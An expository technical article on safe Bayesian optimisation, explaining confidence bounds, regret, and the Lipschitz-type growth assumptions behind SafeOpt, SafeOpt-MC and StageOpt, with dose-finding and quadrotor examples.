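# Growth bounds in safe optimisation: why regret guarantees need a limit on how fast the objective rises and a minimum rate at which the safety constraint rises

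## What is safe optimisation, and what do its guarantees promise?

Safe optimisation is the search for the best setting of an unknown system when some settings are dangerous and nobody knows exactly which in advance. The optimiser tries a setting, measures how well it worked and how close it came to a safety limit, and uses both measurements to pick the next one. Every setting it tries must be safe, including the early ones, when it has little data. Safe optimisation is a branch of Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods that fit a statistical model to a few expensive, noisy trials and use it to choose the next one. Much of the demand comes from robotics and control, where a badly tuned controller can break the machine. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 110 papers that ran Bayesian optimisation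 on physical hardware.

A simpler example is a phase I trial of conventional chemotherapy, which aims to find the maximum tolerated dose, roughly the highest dose that keeps unacceptable toxicity below a specified share of patients. The usual reasoning is that benefit and toxicity rise together, so the highest tolerable dose is also the most effective. *Estimands for Early‐Phase Dose Optimization Trials in Oncology* calls this reasoning questionable for many newer drugs. Checkpoint inhibitors, for instance, release a brake on the immune system by binding to receptors on T cells, and once those receptors are full, extra drug has no further effect on the tumour. *Bayesian Approaches in Drug Development* describes the dose–response curves of modern targeted drugs as frequently non-monotone, meaning that a higher dose can be less effective.

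Toxicity $g(s)$ and benefit $f(s)$ are both unknown functions of the dose $s$, which runs from 0 (no drug) to 1 (the largest dose anyone would consider). Toxicity rises with the dose and must stay at or below a limit $h$. Benefit may rise and then fall. Suppose toxicity is the share of patients with a serious side effect, given by $g(s) = 1/(1+e^{4-8s})$, and the limit is $h = 0.3$. The largest safe dose is then about 0.39, though the investigators don't know this. If benefit peaks at 0.25, the best dose is well inside the safe range, and raising it to 0.39 increases toxicity and reduces benefit. If benefit peaks at 0.6, the best safe dose is about 0.39, and a search that stops at a lower dose misses some of the available benefit.

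### The formal problem

An action is a pair $(s, x)$. The safety variable $s$ lies in $[0,1]$, and $x$ collects everything else under control, such as the dose of a second drug. In round $t$ the algorithm chooses $(s_t, x_t)$ and receives two noisy readings, $f(s_t,x_t)$ plus an error and $g(s_t,x_t)$ plus an error. The standard assumption is that the errors are sub-Gaussian with constant $R$: their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $R$. The algorithm tries to make $f$ large subject to

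$$\Pr\big[\, g(s_t, x_t) \le h \ \text{ for every round } t \ge 1 \,\big] \ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

The probability applies to all rounds together. With $\delta = 0.05$, there is at least a 95% chance that the entire trial includes no unsafe dose. This is a much stronger guarantee than allowing 5% of the doses to be unsafe. In general, no algorithm that learns from noisy readings can reduce $\delta$ to zero, because a run of misleading readings can make a toxic dose look mild.

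Most algorithms also need a seed set, a collection of actions known to be safe before the search begins. *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints* (Losalka and Scarlett, 2024), whose first motivating application is dose finding, assumes that $s = 0$ is safe for every $x$. Since $g$ increases with $s$, the safe values of $s$ for a given $x$ form an interval starting at 0, so it is fair to judge the algorithm against the best safe action anywhere. An algorithm that starts from an isolated seed may be unable to reach part of the safe region, so the fair comparison is with the best action it could have reached.

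SafeOpt, from which most other algorithms in the field descend, originally used a single function as both the objective $f$ and the safety measure $g$. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) separated the two because a single function works poorly for robots, where an aggressive controller can track its target closely on average and still overshoot its limits.

### From observations to confidence bounds

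If $f$ and $g$ could be any functions at all, a reading at one dose would reveal nothing about the dose next to it. Gaussian process regression supplies the missing link. It starts from a kernel $k(a,b)$, a formula for how strongly the values at actions $a$ and $b$ go together before any data arrive. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

$$k(a,b) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|a-b\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

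which equals 1 when $a=b$ and fades as the two move apart. The length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly it fades. After $t$ readings $y_t$ at actions $a_1,\dots,a_t$, the model has a mean and a variance at every action $a$:

$$\mu_t(a) = k_t(a)^\top (K_t+\lambda I)^{-1} y_t, \qquad \sigma_t^2(a) = k(a,a) - k_t(a)^\top (K_t+\lambda I)^{-1} k_t(a).$$

$K_t$ is the matrix of kernel values between the actions tried so far, $k_t(a)$ lists the kernel values between those actions and $a$, and $\lambda$ is the model's assumed noise variance. The mean is a weighted sum of the readings. The variance starts at $k(a,a)$ and shrinks near the data. For a fixed kernel, it depends on where the readings were taken but not on their values.

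The model is a tool for calculation, and using it doesn't require believing that the toxicity curve really came from a Gaussian process. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, state that the model is only an aid to designing the algorithm. They treat the true function as fixed and unknown, and assume a limit on its complexity. Each kernel has an associated space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). Each function in that space has a norm, which is small for functions that vary gently, as measured by the kernel, and large for wiggly ones. They assume that the true function's norm is at most a known number $B$.

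Given that assumption, Chowdhury and Gopalan prove that the true function lies within $\mu_{t-1}(a) \pm \beta_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(a)$, with

$$\beta_t = B + R\sqrt{2\big(\gamma_{t-1} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)\big)} .$$

The upper end of the interval is the upper confidence bound (UCB) and the lower end is the lower confidence bound (LCB). The two terms of $\beta_t$ cover two sources of error. Where data are thin, the posterior mean sags towards zero whatever the truth is, and $B$ limits how far off that can put it. The square root covers the noise. It contains $\gamma_{t-1}$, the maximum information gain, which is the most that $t-1$ readings could reveal about the function under the chosen kernel:

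$$\gamma_T = \max_{a_1,\dots,a_T} \tfrac12 \log\det\big(I + \lambda^{-1}K_T\big).$$

For example, take $\ell = 0.2$, $\lambda = 1$, $B = 2$ and $R = 0.1$, and suppose the trial has ten readings so far, all at dose 0.2. The information gain from ten readings is at most $\tfrac12\cdot 10\ln 2 \approx 3.5$. Splitting $\delta = 0.05$ equally between $f$ and $g$ replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln 40$, and $\beta$ is then about 2.4.

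| Dose | Kernel value with dose 0.2 | Posterior standard deviation | Half-width of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 1.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 2.38 |

At dose 0.6 the ten readings are practically no help, because a function with norm at most 2 under this kernel always stays between −2 and 2 anyway. Even at dose 0.2 the interval is far too wide to check a toxicity limit of 0.3. Narrowing it enough would take much more data or a smaller $B$. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) warn in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that bounds of this type tend to be conservative, sometimes enough to prevent exploration completely.

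The bounds must hold for all actions and all rounds at once, as Fiedler and colleagues spell out. The ordinary 95% interval that the model gives at each dose is not enough, because it covers only one dose at one moment and a safe search relies on many such intervals. If a trial uses 100 of them and their errors are independent, the chance that all 100 hold is $0.95^{100}$, about 0.6%. The search also adds to the problem by looking for doses whose toxicity appears to be just under the limit, since the doses that pass this test are disproportionately the ones whose toxicity the model has underestimated.

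Suppose that the algorithm only tries seed actions and actions whose upper confidence bound for $g$ is at most $h$. These actions make up the certified safe set. Whenever the confidence bounds hold, $g$ is no larger than its upper bound, so every action in the set is safe. The bounds hold in all rounds simultaneously with probability $1-\delta$, so the algorithm tries only safe actions with at least that probability.

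How wide the bounds must be over a long run depends on how fast $\gamma_T$ grows. With $d$ controlled variables, it grows like $(\log T)^{d+1}/(\log\log T)^d$ for the squared exponential kernel and like $T^{d/(2\nu+d)}$ for the Matérn kernel, a rougher alternative whose parameter $\nu$ sets the smoothness. *Maximum effective dimension and information gain* (Janz, 2026) shows that these growth rates cannot be improved by more than constant factors. *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026) constructs a kernel, and a way of choosing actions in response to earlier readings, for which the error reaches the order of $B$ plus a multiple of $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$. A formula for $\beta_t$ that works for every kernel therefore cannot drop the $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$. It is still unknown whether the squared exponential and Matérn kernels allow narrower bounds.

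### Regret

Safety alone is easy to get: give every patient dose zero. The other half of the guarantee concerns how much benefit the search gives up, and regret is the measure of it. Let $(s_*, x_*)$ be the best safe action. The cumulative regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[ f(s_*,x_*) - f(s_t,x_t) \big],$$

while the simple regret is the gap between $f(s_*,x_*)$ and the value of $f$ at the one action that the algorithm recommends at the end.

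Cumulative regret almost always keeps growing, so what matters is how fast. It is sublinear if $R_T/T$ tends to zero, that is, if the average loss per round dies away. Here are a regret of $\sqrt T$ and a regret of $cT$ with $c = 0.1$, which agree at round 100:

| Rounds $T$ | $R_T=\sqrt T$ | Average per round | $R_T = 0.1\,T$ | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 |
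| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 100,000 | 0.1 |

An algorithm with linear regret is still paying the same price per round after a million rounds.

The classic result without a safety constraint is from Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*. Their algorithm, GP-UCB, always tries the action with the highest upper confidence bound. Its regret is of order $\beta_T\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$, where $\beta_T$ multiplies the standard deviation as above. Since $\beta_T$ grows like $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$, the regret is of order $\gamma_T\sqrt T$. This is sublinear for the squared exponential kernel. For the Matérn kernel it is sublinear only when $\nu > d/2$, though sharper confidence bounds remove this restriction. Ma and Scarlett (2026), in *A General $\widetilde{\Omega}(\sqrt{T\gamma_T})$ Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits*,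 prove that for essentially any continuous kernel no algorithm can guarantee regret better than $\sqrt{T\gamma_T/\log T}$, up to a constant. Safe search cannot do better in general, because the unconstrained problem is the case where $h$ is so high that every action is safe.

A search with low cumulative regret has found a good action because, as Srinivas and colleagues point out, the best action tried so far is at least as good as the average one. But a search can also find a good action and still have high cumulative regret. *HapBO* (2026), which steers Bayesian optimisation with experts' hints in plain language, gives an example with two options, $a$ and $b$, where $b$ is worse by a fixed amount and a misleading hint keeps pulling the search back to it. Once the search has tried $a$, as it eventually must, the best option it has sampled has zero regret, but its cumulative regret keeps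 growing in proportion to $T$. *HapBO* accepts this because campaigns of 8 to 30 trials are judged by the best configuration found. That is reasonable when the trials are test runs of a machine, but in a drug trial each round is somebody's treatment. Losalka and Scarlett want low cumulative regret because it means more benefit for the participants during the trial.

The safety constraint adds a source of regret that ordinary optimisation does not have. Write $a_*$ for the best safe action, $a_t$ for the action taken and $a_t^\dagger$ for the best action in the current certified safe set. Then

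$$f(a_*) - f(a_t) \;=\; \underbrace{f(a_*) - f(a_t^\dagger)}_{\text{certified set too small}} \;+\; \underbrace{f(a_t^\dagger) - f(a_t)}_{\text{poor choice within it}} .$$

This split comes from *Quantum Safe-Set Bayesian Optimization for Quality Improvement in Fuselage Assembly* (2025), with the signs reversed. Shrinking the left-hand gap requires enlarging the certified set, and the trials that enlarge it do not necessarily have high benefit.

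When the aim is a good dose for every $x$, as when $x$ describes the patient, Losalka and Scarlett use two other sums. The first compares each dose given with the best safe dose for the same $x$. An algorithm could keep this sum low by always treating the same kind of patient, so the second adds up each round's largest gap, over all $x$, between the best safe dose and the algorithm's current best guess.

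### Two ceilings and a floor

A confidence bound on its own does not settle how quickly a function may change between one dose and the next, and the algorithms add explicit restrictions on that. A function has global Lipschitz constant $L$ if, for all actions $a$ and $b$,

$$|f(a)-f(b)| \le L\,\|a-b\| .$$

The restriction covers rises and falls, in every direction. SafeOpt and its close relatives use a constant of this kind. M-SafeOpt, Losalka and Scarlett's algorithm, uses two others, which concern only changes in $s$ with $x$ held fixed. For all $s' < s$,

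$$f(s,x) - f(s',x) \le L_f\,(s-s'), \qquad g(s,x)-g(s',x) \ge L'_g\,(s-s').$$

$L_f$ is an upper bound on how fast benefit can rise with dose. $L'_g$, which must be positive, is a lower bound on how fast toxicity rises.

One piecewise linear benefit curve rises from 0 to 0.6 as the dose goes from 0 to 0.3, stays level until 0.5, falls to 0 at dose 0.6, and stays level after that. Its slopes are 2, 0, −6 and 0. The steep drop means $L$ must be at least 6, but $L_f = 2$ is enough because $L_f$ limits only how fast the curve rises. The flat stretches and the drop rule out any positive floor on the slope. Other curves fail different combinations of these conditions. The table gives the tightest constant that works for each curve on $[0,1]$.

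| Curve | $L$ | Ceiling on rises ($L_f$) | Floor on growth ($L'_g$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four-stroke benefit curve | 6 | 2 | none |
| The toxicity curve $1/(1+e^{4-8s})$ | 2 | 2 | 0.14 |
| $\sqrt{s}$ | none | none | 0.5 |
| $1-\sqrt{s}$ | none | any positive number | none |
| $s^2$ | 2 | 2 | none |

The curve $\sqrt s$ is infinitely steep at zero, so its slope has no upper limit, but it always rises by at least 0.5 per unit. The slope of $s^2$ does have an upper limit, but it is zero at $s = 0$, so no positive $L'_g$ works even though the curve is strictly increasing. Knowing that toxicity increases with dose therefore doesn't establish a minimum rate of increase.

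Every Lipschitz constant for $f$ is also a valid $L_f$, but a valid $L_f$ need not be a Lipschitz constant, which is why Losalka and Scarlett call their assumption milder. An overestimate of $L$ or $L_f$ is still a valid constant, as is an underestimate of $L'_g$.

### How a norm bound yields a Lipschitz constant

The ceilings are not wholly separate from the norm bound $B$. In an RKHS, the value of a function at $a$ equals its inner product with the kernel function $k(a,\cdot)$. Subtract two such values and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

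$$|f(a)-f(b)| = \big|\langle f,\; k(a,\cdot)-k(b,\cdot)\rangle\big| \;\le\; \|f\|\,\big\|k(a,\cdot)-k(b,\cdot)\big\| \;\le\; B\, d_k(a,b),$$

where the kernel distance $d_k$ satisfies $d_k(a,b)^2 = k(a,a) - 2k(a,b) + k(b,b)$. Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, calls the result folklore and gives this proof. For the squared exponential kernel, with $r = \|a-b\|$,

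$$d_k(a,b)^2 = 2\big(1-e^{-r^2/2\ell^2}\big) \le \frac{r^2}{\ell^2},$$

because $1-e^{-u}\le u$. So $|f(a)-f(b)| \le (B/\ell)\,r$, and $L = B/\ell$ is a valid Lipschitz constant. With $B = 2$ and $\ell = 0.2$ it equals 10. No smaller number would do for every function with that norm: $B\,\tfrac{s-c}{\ell}\,e^{-(s-c)^2/2\ell^2}$ has norm $B$ on the whole line and slope exactly $B/\ell$ at $s = c$.

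Over longer distances, the kernel distance gives a tighter limit. Between doses 0.4 apart, $L = 10$ allows a change of 4, while $B\,d_k$ allows only 2.63. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) take advantage of this in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* by building their safe set from $B\,d_k$, without a separate $L$.

How kernel distance relates to ordinary distance depends on the kernel. For the roughest common Matérn kernel, $e^{-r/\ell}$, the squared kernel distance is about $2r/\ell$ when $r$ is small, so $d_k$ shrinks only like $\sqrt r$ and there is no finite $L$. Computing $L$ also requires a value for $B$. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), there is currently no way to derive $B$ from the knowledge that engineers typically have. If $B$ is a guess, the $L$ computed from it is also a guess.

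A norm bound cannot guarantee a positive minimum growth rate $L'_g$. Dividing a toxicity curve by ten divides both its norm and its minimum growth rate by ten, so the new curve still satisfies the bound $B$ but rises more slowly. Repeated scaling approaches the zero function, which satisfies every norm bound and never rises. A positive $L'_g$ therefore has to come from knowledge about the drug.

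## How do SafeOpt, SafeOpt-MC and StageOpt use a global Lipschitz constant?

In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) use a global Lipschitz constant $L$ to certify new actions in SafeOpt. The test takes the upper confidence bound for $g$ at an action that is already certified and adds the most that $g$ could rise between that action and the new one, which $L$ determines. If the total is at most $h$, the new action is safe. A search can also certify an action by checking that the action's own upper confidence bound is at most $h$. Stenger and colleagues describe SafeOpt's way of identifying the safe set as the most popular one, and Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, name eight algorithms that it inspired, including SafeOpt-MC and StageOpt. Both keep the Lipschitz test in their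 original form.

### SafeOpt, round by round

SafeOpt chooses from a finite set of actions to maximise a single unknown reward function, which must never fall below a threshold at the actions it chooses. With the signs reversed, the task is to minimise $g$ while keeping it at or below $h$ throughout. For example, $g$ could be a robot's tracking error, which should be as small as possible and causes a crash if it gets too large.

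The algorithm needs a kernel, a seed set $S_0$, the threshold $h$, the constant $L$ and a distance $d(a,b)$ between actions. Each round has five steps.

1. Update the confidence intervals. For every action, SafeOpt keeps only the part of the model's new interval that overlaps with the previous round's interval. So $\text{UCB}_t(a)$ can only fall over time, and $\text{LCB}_t(a)$ can only rise. For seed actions, the upper end starts at $h$.

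2. Enlarge the certified safe set, using every action $a$ certified so far:
$$S_t = \{\, b : \text{UCB}_t(a) + L\,d(a,b) \le h \ \text{ for some } a \in S_{t-1} \,\}.$$

3. Find the expanders, the certified actions that might help to certify something new:
$$G_t = \{\, a \in S_t : \text{LCB}_t(a) + L\,d(a,b) \le h \ \text{ for some } b \notin S_t \,\}.$$

4. Find the potential maximisers, the certified actions that might still be the best. With the signs reversed, these are the actions whose $\text{LCB}_t$ is no higher than the lowest $\text{UCB}_t$ in the certified set.

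5. Among the expanders and potential maximisers, try the action with the widest interval, and add the reading to the data.

The overlap in step 1 stops the safe set from shrinking. Without it, the interval at an action that the search hasn't revisited could widen as the multiplier $\beta_t$ grows with time, and the action might no longer be certified as safe. The overlap is valid because the true value lies in every interval whenever the confidence bounds hold.

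The expander test is the certification test with the lower bound in place of the upper one. Suppose that $h = 1$ and $L = 2$, that the interval at $a$ is $[0.5, 0.9]$, and that the nearest uncertified action is 0.1 away. The upper bound gives $0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1$, which is above $h$, so $a$ cannot certify its neighbour yet. The lower bound gives $0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7$, so $a$ might certify it after more readings and is therefore an expander. If more readings narrow the interval to $[0.85, 0.9]$, the lower bound gives $0.85 + 0.2 = 1.05$, so no further reading at $a$ can certify the neighbour, and $a$ is no longer an expander.

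Many certified actions are neither expanders nor potential maximisers, and SafeOpt never tries them, however uncertain the model is about their values. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, which introduced SafeOpt-MC, explains that the two lists are defined to exclude these actions, because a search that always tried the most uncertain safe action would end up learning the whole function.

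### How far one step can go

Rearranging the certification test gives the longest step that SafeOpt can take from an action $a$:

$$d(a,b) \le \frac{h - \text{UCB}_t(a)}{L}.$$

With $h = 1$ and an upper confidence bound of 0.6, the safety margin is 0.4, which allows a step of 0.2 if $L = 2$ but only 0.1 if $L = 4$. If the algorithm assumes $L = 2$ when the true slope is 4, it takes a step of 0.2. If $g$ is 0.6 at the starting point, it can then reach $0.6 + 4 \times 0.2 = 1.4$, which is unsafe. This can happen even if the Gaussian process model is correct and its confidence interval at the starting point is valid, because the error comes entirely from the extrapolation.

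The safety guarantee uses only half of the Lipschitz condition, the limit on how fast $g$ can rise as the search moves away from a safe action. In SafeOpt, $g = -f$, so this half limits how fast the objective can fall as the dose rises. The growth bound $L_f$ does not provide that limit.

Because $L$ is global, the steepest part of the function limits the step length everywhere. The toxicity curve from the dose example, $1/(1+e^{4-8s})$, needs $L = 2$ because its slope reaches 2 at dose 0.5. That dose is well above the largest safe dose of 0.39, and the slope at dose 0 is only 0.14. Even if the investigators knew that toxicity at dose 0 is exactly 0.018, the longest first step under a limit of 0.3 would be $(0.3-0.018)/2 \approx 0.14$.

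### The reachable set

SafeOpt can't promise to find the best safe action. Readings are noisy, so after finitely many of them the algorithm knows $g$ only up to some error $\varepsilon$. It can also move only by Lipschitz steps, and if a band of unsafe actions surrounds the seed, it cannot cross. Sui and colleagues therefore define what a search of this kind could certify if it knew $g$ up to $\varepsilon$ on a safe set $S$:

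$$R_\varepsilon(S) = S \cup \{\, b : g(a) + \varepsilon + L\,d(a,b) \le h \ \text{ for some } a \in S \,\}.$$

Repeating this operation on its own result until the set stops changing gives the reachable set $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$. The best action in this set is the benchmark for SafeOpt.

For example, let $g(s) = 0.4 + s$ and $h = 1$, so the true safe boundary is at dose 0.6. The seed is dose 0, the error is $\varepsilon = 0.05$, and the available doses are multiples of 0.02. The true slope is 1, so every $L$ in this table is valid.

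| $L$ | Longest first step | Highest dose reached | Enlargements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 14 |
| 30 | none | 0 | 0 |

With a continuous range of doses, all four searches would approach 0.55, and a larger $L$ would only make the steps shorter and more numerous. On a grid, a step shorter than the spacing doesn't reach another dose. The search with $L = 10$ stops at 0.36 because the next step would have to be 0.02 long and its bound allows only 0.019. A finer grid would help, but it would also add actions to the reachable set, and the number of trials the theorem requires grows with the size of that set.

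Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022) explain in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* that the Lipschitz step, in exchange for this caution, gives the search a target that does not depend on the particular run. This target is the reachable set, which depends only on $g$, $L$, $\varepsilon$, $h$ and the seed, so it is fixed before the first reading, although nobody knows what it is. A search that expands by the Gaussian process's own predictions has no obvious target of this kind, because it is hard to predict how far the model will generalise from noisy readings.

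Sui and colleagues remark that no algorithm that can learn the function only up to $\varepsilon$ could certify anything outside $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$. This is true of algorithms that extrapolate using only $L$, but a kernel model with a norm bound contains more information. SafeOpt can use that information with a small change, which is to also certify $b$ when $b$'s own upper confidence bound is at most $h$. The modified version is less sensitive to the choice of $L$ and can even run without a Lipschitz constant.

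### What the SafeOpt theorem guarantees

The theorem assumes that $L$ is a valid Lipschitz constant, that the norm bound holds, that the noise is bounded and that the seed actions really are safe. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every action that SafeOpt tries is then safe. From round $t^*$ on, the certified action with the lowest upper confidence bound for $g$ is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best action in $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$. Here $t^*$ is the smallest whole number for which

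$$\frac{t^*}{\beta_{t^*}^2\,\gamma_{t^*}} \ \ge\ \frac{C_1\big(|\bar R_0(S_0)|+1\big)}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad C_1 = \frac{8}{\ln(1+\sigma^{-2})}.$$

The original has $\beta$ where this formula has $\beta^2$, because Sui and colleagues write the half-width of the interval as $\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}$.

On the left, the confidence multiplier $\beta$ and the information gain $\gamma$ both grow with time, so $t^*$ has to grow faster than they do. On the right, $|\bar R_0(S_0)|$ is the number of actions that the search could certify as safe if it knew $g$ exactly. The noise variance is $\sigma^2$, and $C_1$ rises from about 1.7 at $\sigma = 0.1$ to 11.5 at $\sigma = 1$. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the right-hand side. $L$ does not appear in the inequality, but it affects the size of the reachable set $\bar R_0(S_0)$. Overestimating $L$ can make $t^*$ smaller, because it shrinks this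 set and leaves the search less to discover.

The proof shows why the certification test, the expander test and the benchmark must all use the same $L$. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* gives the full proof for several constraints. For one function, it goes as follows.

Consider a stretch of rounds in which the safe set does not grow. The lists of expanders and potential maximisers can only shrink during that stretch, and SafeOpt always tries the action with the widest interval, so the width $w_t$ at the chosen action never increases. The information gain limits the sum of the squared widths to $C_1\beta_t^2\gamma_t$. The latest width is the smallest, so its square is at most the average. If the stretch began at round $t_0$,

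$$w_t \le \sqrt{\frac{C_1\,\beta_t^2\,\gamma_t}{t-t_0}} .$$

After about $C_1\beta^2\gamma/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, every expander and potential maximiser has an interval no wider than $\varepsilon$.

Suppose part of $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$ is still uncertified. Then some uncertified $b$ and certified $a$ satisfy $g(a)+\varepsilon+L\,d(a,b)\le h$. The lower bound at $a$ is no higher than $g(a)$, so $a$ passes the expander test. Its interval is therefore no wider than $\varepsilon$, and its upper bound is at most $g(a)+\varepsilon$. Hence $\text{UCB}(a) + L\,d(a,b) \le h$, so the algorithm must already have certified $b$, which contradicts the choice of $b$. So within that many rounds either the safe set grows or it already contains all of $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$.

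Each enlargement adds at least one action, and the certified set never extends beyond $\bar R_0(S_0)$, so the number of such stretches is limited, which is why the theorem includes a count of actions. Once the set has stopped growing and every potential maximiser has an interval no wider than $\varepsilon$, the recommended action is at most $\varepsilon$ worse than the best in the set.

The resulting numbers are far too large to plan an experiment with. For 100 reachable actions, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the theorem would require about 350,000 rounds even if $\beta$ stayed at 2 and $\gamma$ at 5. The proof allows for the worst case, in which the safe set grows by one action at a time and learning has to start from scratch after each enlargement.

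The original confidence multiplier adds to the problem by widening the confidence intervals. Sui and colleagues use $\beta_t^2 = 2B^2 + 300\,\gamma_t\ln^3(t/\delta)$, from Srinivas and colleagues' analysis of GP-UCB. For the earlier example with ten readings at dose 0.2, this formula gives a multiplier of nearly 400, while Chowdhury and Gopalan's later bound gives 2.4. Fiedler and colleagues infer from the SafeOpt paper's descriptions that its experiments must have used some heuristic value instead.

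### The original SafeOpt experiments

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with GP-UCB, which ignores safety, and with a simple variant they call Safe-UCB. Safe-UCB certifies actions as SafeOpt does, but it always tries the certified action that looks most promising and never explores to enlarge the certified set.

One experiment used 100 random functions on a 50 × 50 grid and ran Safe-UCB and SafeOpt for 100 rounds from each of 100 random safe seeds per function. On average, SafeOpt ended closer to the best reachable value. Safe-UCB sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because expanding the safe set required trying poor actions near the threshold. Both algorithms rarely tried an unsafe action, while GP-UCB tried a number of them. $L$ was estimated from the gradients of several functions drawn from the same model, whereas the theorem assumes it is known.

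The other two tests used recorded data. One recommended films from a set of 1,682 and treated any rating below the overall mean as unsafe. For a user who had given *Return of the Jedi* the highest rating, SafeOpt's first four suggestions all scored above the threshold, while GP-UCB's fourth, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, fell below it. The other test used muscle responses from rats with spinal cord injuries, recorded over 351 electrical stimulations with 126 electrode configurations. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB both explored a large part of the reachable set safely and obtained very similar average responses. GP-UCB soon chose an unsafe configuration. The evidence for expanders therefore comes mostly from the random functions, where Safe-UCB's failure to expand hurt its performance.

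### SafeOpt-MC: a separate objective and several constraints

*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* splits the single function into an objective $f$ and constraints $g_1,\dots,g_q$, each with its own limit $h_i$. A new action $b$ now has to pass the Lipschitz test for every constraint:

$$\text{for each } i \text{ there is some } a_i \in S_{t-1} \text{ with } \ \text{UCB}^i_t(a_i) + L\,d(a_i,b) \le h_i .$$

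The starting points $a_i$ may differ between constraints. For example, trying one controller might show that $b$ won't overheat the motor, and trying another might show that $b$ won't make the robot oscillate. An action counts as an expander if it could help certify a new action for at least one constraint. Potential maximisers are now the certified actions whose upper confidence bound for $f$ is at least as high as the highest lower bound for $f$. In each round, SafeOpt-MC compares the confidence intervals for all $q+1$ functions at all expanders and potential maximisers, and tries the action with the widest interval.

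The theorem has the same form as before, with $\gamma_{(q+1)t}$ in place of $\gamma_t$ because each trial now yields $q+1$ readings. The target is the best value of $f$ in the reachable set, and that set depends only on the constraints.

The paper assumes that $f$ and all the constraints share one Lipschitz constant, and notes that the constants could differ. But the proof never uses a Lipschitz constant for $f$. The safe set, the expanders and the reachable set involve only the constraints, as does the induction showing that every certified action is safe. The argument that the final recommendation is good needs only narrow confidence intervals for $f$, and a bound on the norm of $f$ is enough to get them.

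The theorem needs no limit on how fast $f$ changes because its benchmark is the best reachable dose, not the best safe dose. In the grid example with $L = 2$, the reachable set ends at dose 0.52, while the largest safe dose is 0.6. If benefit rises by 2 per unit of dose over that interval, the best safe dose gives 0.16 more benefit than the best reachable one. If it rises by 50 per unit, the difference is 4. SafeOpt-MC meets its guarantee in both cases because the benchmark excludes doses above 0.52.

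### The quadrotor experiments

In the best-known tests of SafeOpt-MC, the algorithm tuned the position controller of a small commercial quadrotor, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, had already used a modified SafeOpt to tune two gains of a linear controller. The task was to move one metre sideways, and each trial lasted five seconds. The search covered 10,000 combinations of gains, including some certain to cause a crash, and the safety limit ruled out controllers that performed significantly worse than the initial one. After 30 flights the algorithm had found a controller with a smooth, fast response without trying any unsafe gains. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have started with the combination the model was most uncertain about, which makes the quadrotor unstable.

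*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* repeats this result and then covers a nonlinear controller, for which a limit on performance was not enough. When the only safety constraint was on tracking error, the search moved towards increasingly aggressive settings, which tracked the target well but amplified measurement noise, and the experiment ended in a serious crash. The researchers then added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on angular velocity, a tight limit because the one-metre move is difficult to perform below 0.4. With both constraints, the search stopped before reaching the dangerous settings and found better ones with more damping.

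In another test, the quadrotor flew a circle of one metre radius at 1 m/s, with the same limit on angular velocity and a 0.2 m limit on tracking error. The researchers then treated speed as an external condition and used the model learned at 1 m/s to choose safe settings for higher speeds. The quadrotor reached 1.8 m/s before the tracking error hit its limit.

None of these flights tested the Lipschitz step. The researchers found a suitable $L$ hard to specify, so they certified settings using only the Gaussian process bounds, with the multiplier $\beta$ set to 2. The experiments show that separate safety constraints matter and that the overall search strategy works on real hardware, but they don't show how SafeOpt-MC performs in the form that the theorem covers. Some recent applications also leave that form untested. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), for example, uses SafeOpt-MC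 to tune mobile-network settings and defines the safe set by confidence bounds without a Lipschitz term.

### StageOpt: expand first, optimise afterwards

SafeOpt-MC compares interval widths across functions, so when the functions have different units, such as temperature and gripping force, the widest interval depends on the choice of scale. StageOpt, introduced in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018), avoids comparing the objective with the constraints by separating expansion from optimisation. In the expansion stage it tries only expanders, always choosing the one with the widest interval for a safety function. When all those intervals are narrower than $\varepsilon$, or the time set aside for expansion runs out, it switches to running GP-UCB on $f$ within the certified set. In a clinical setting, the first stage could consist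 of questions about comfort, with no measurement of benefit.

StageOpt requires a Lipschitz constant $L_i$ for each safety function but not for the objective. The proof for SafeOpt-MC already implied this, and StageOpt makes it explicit.

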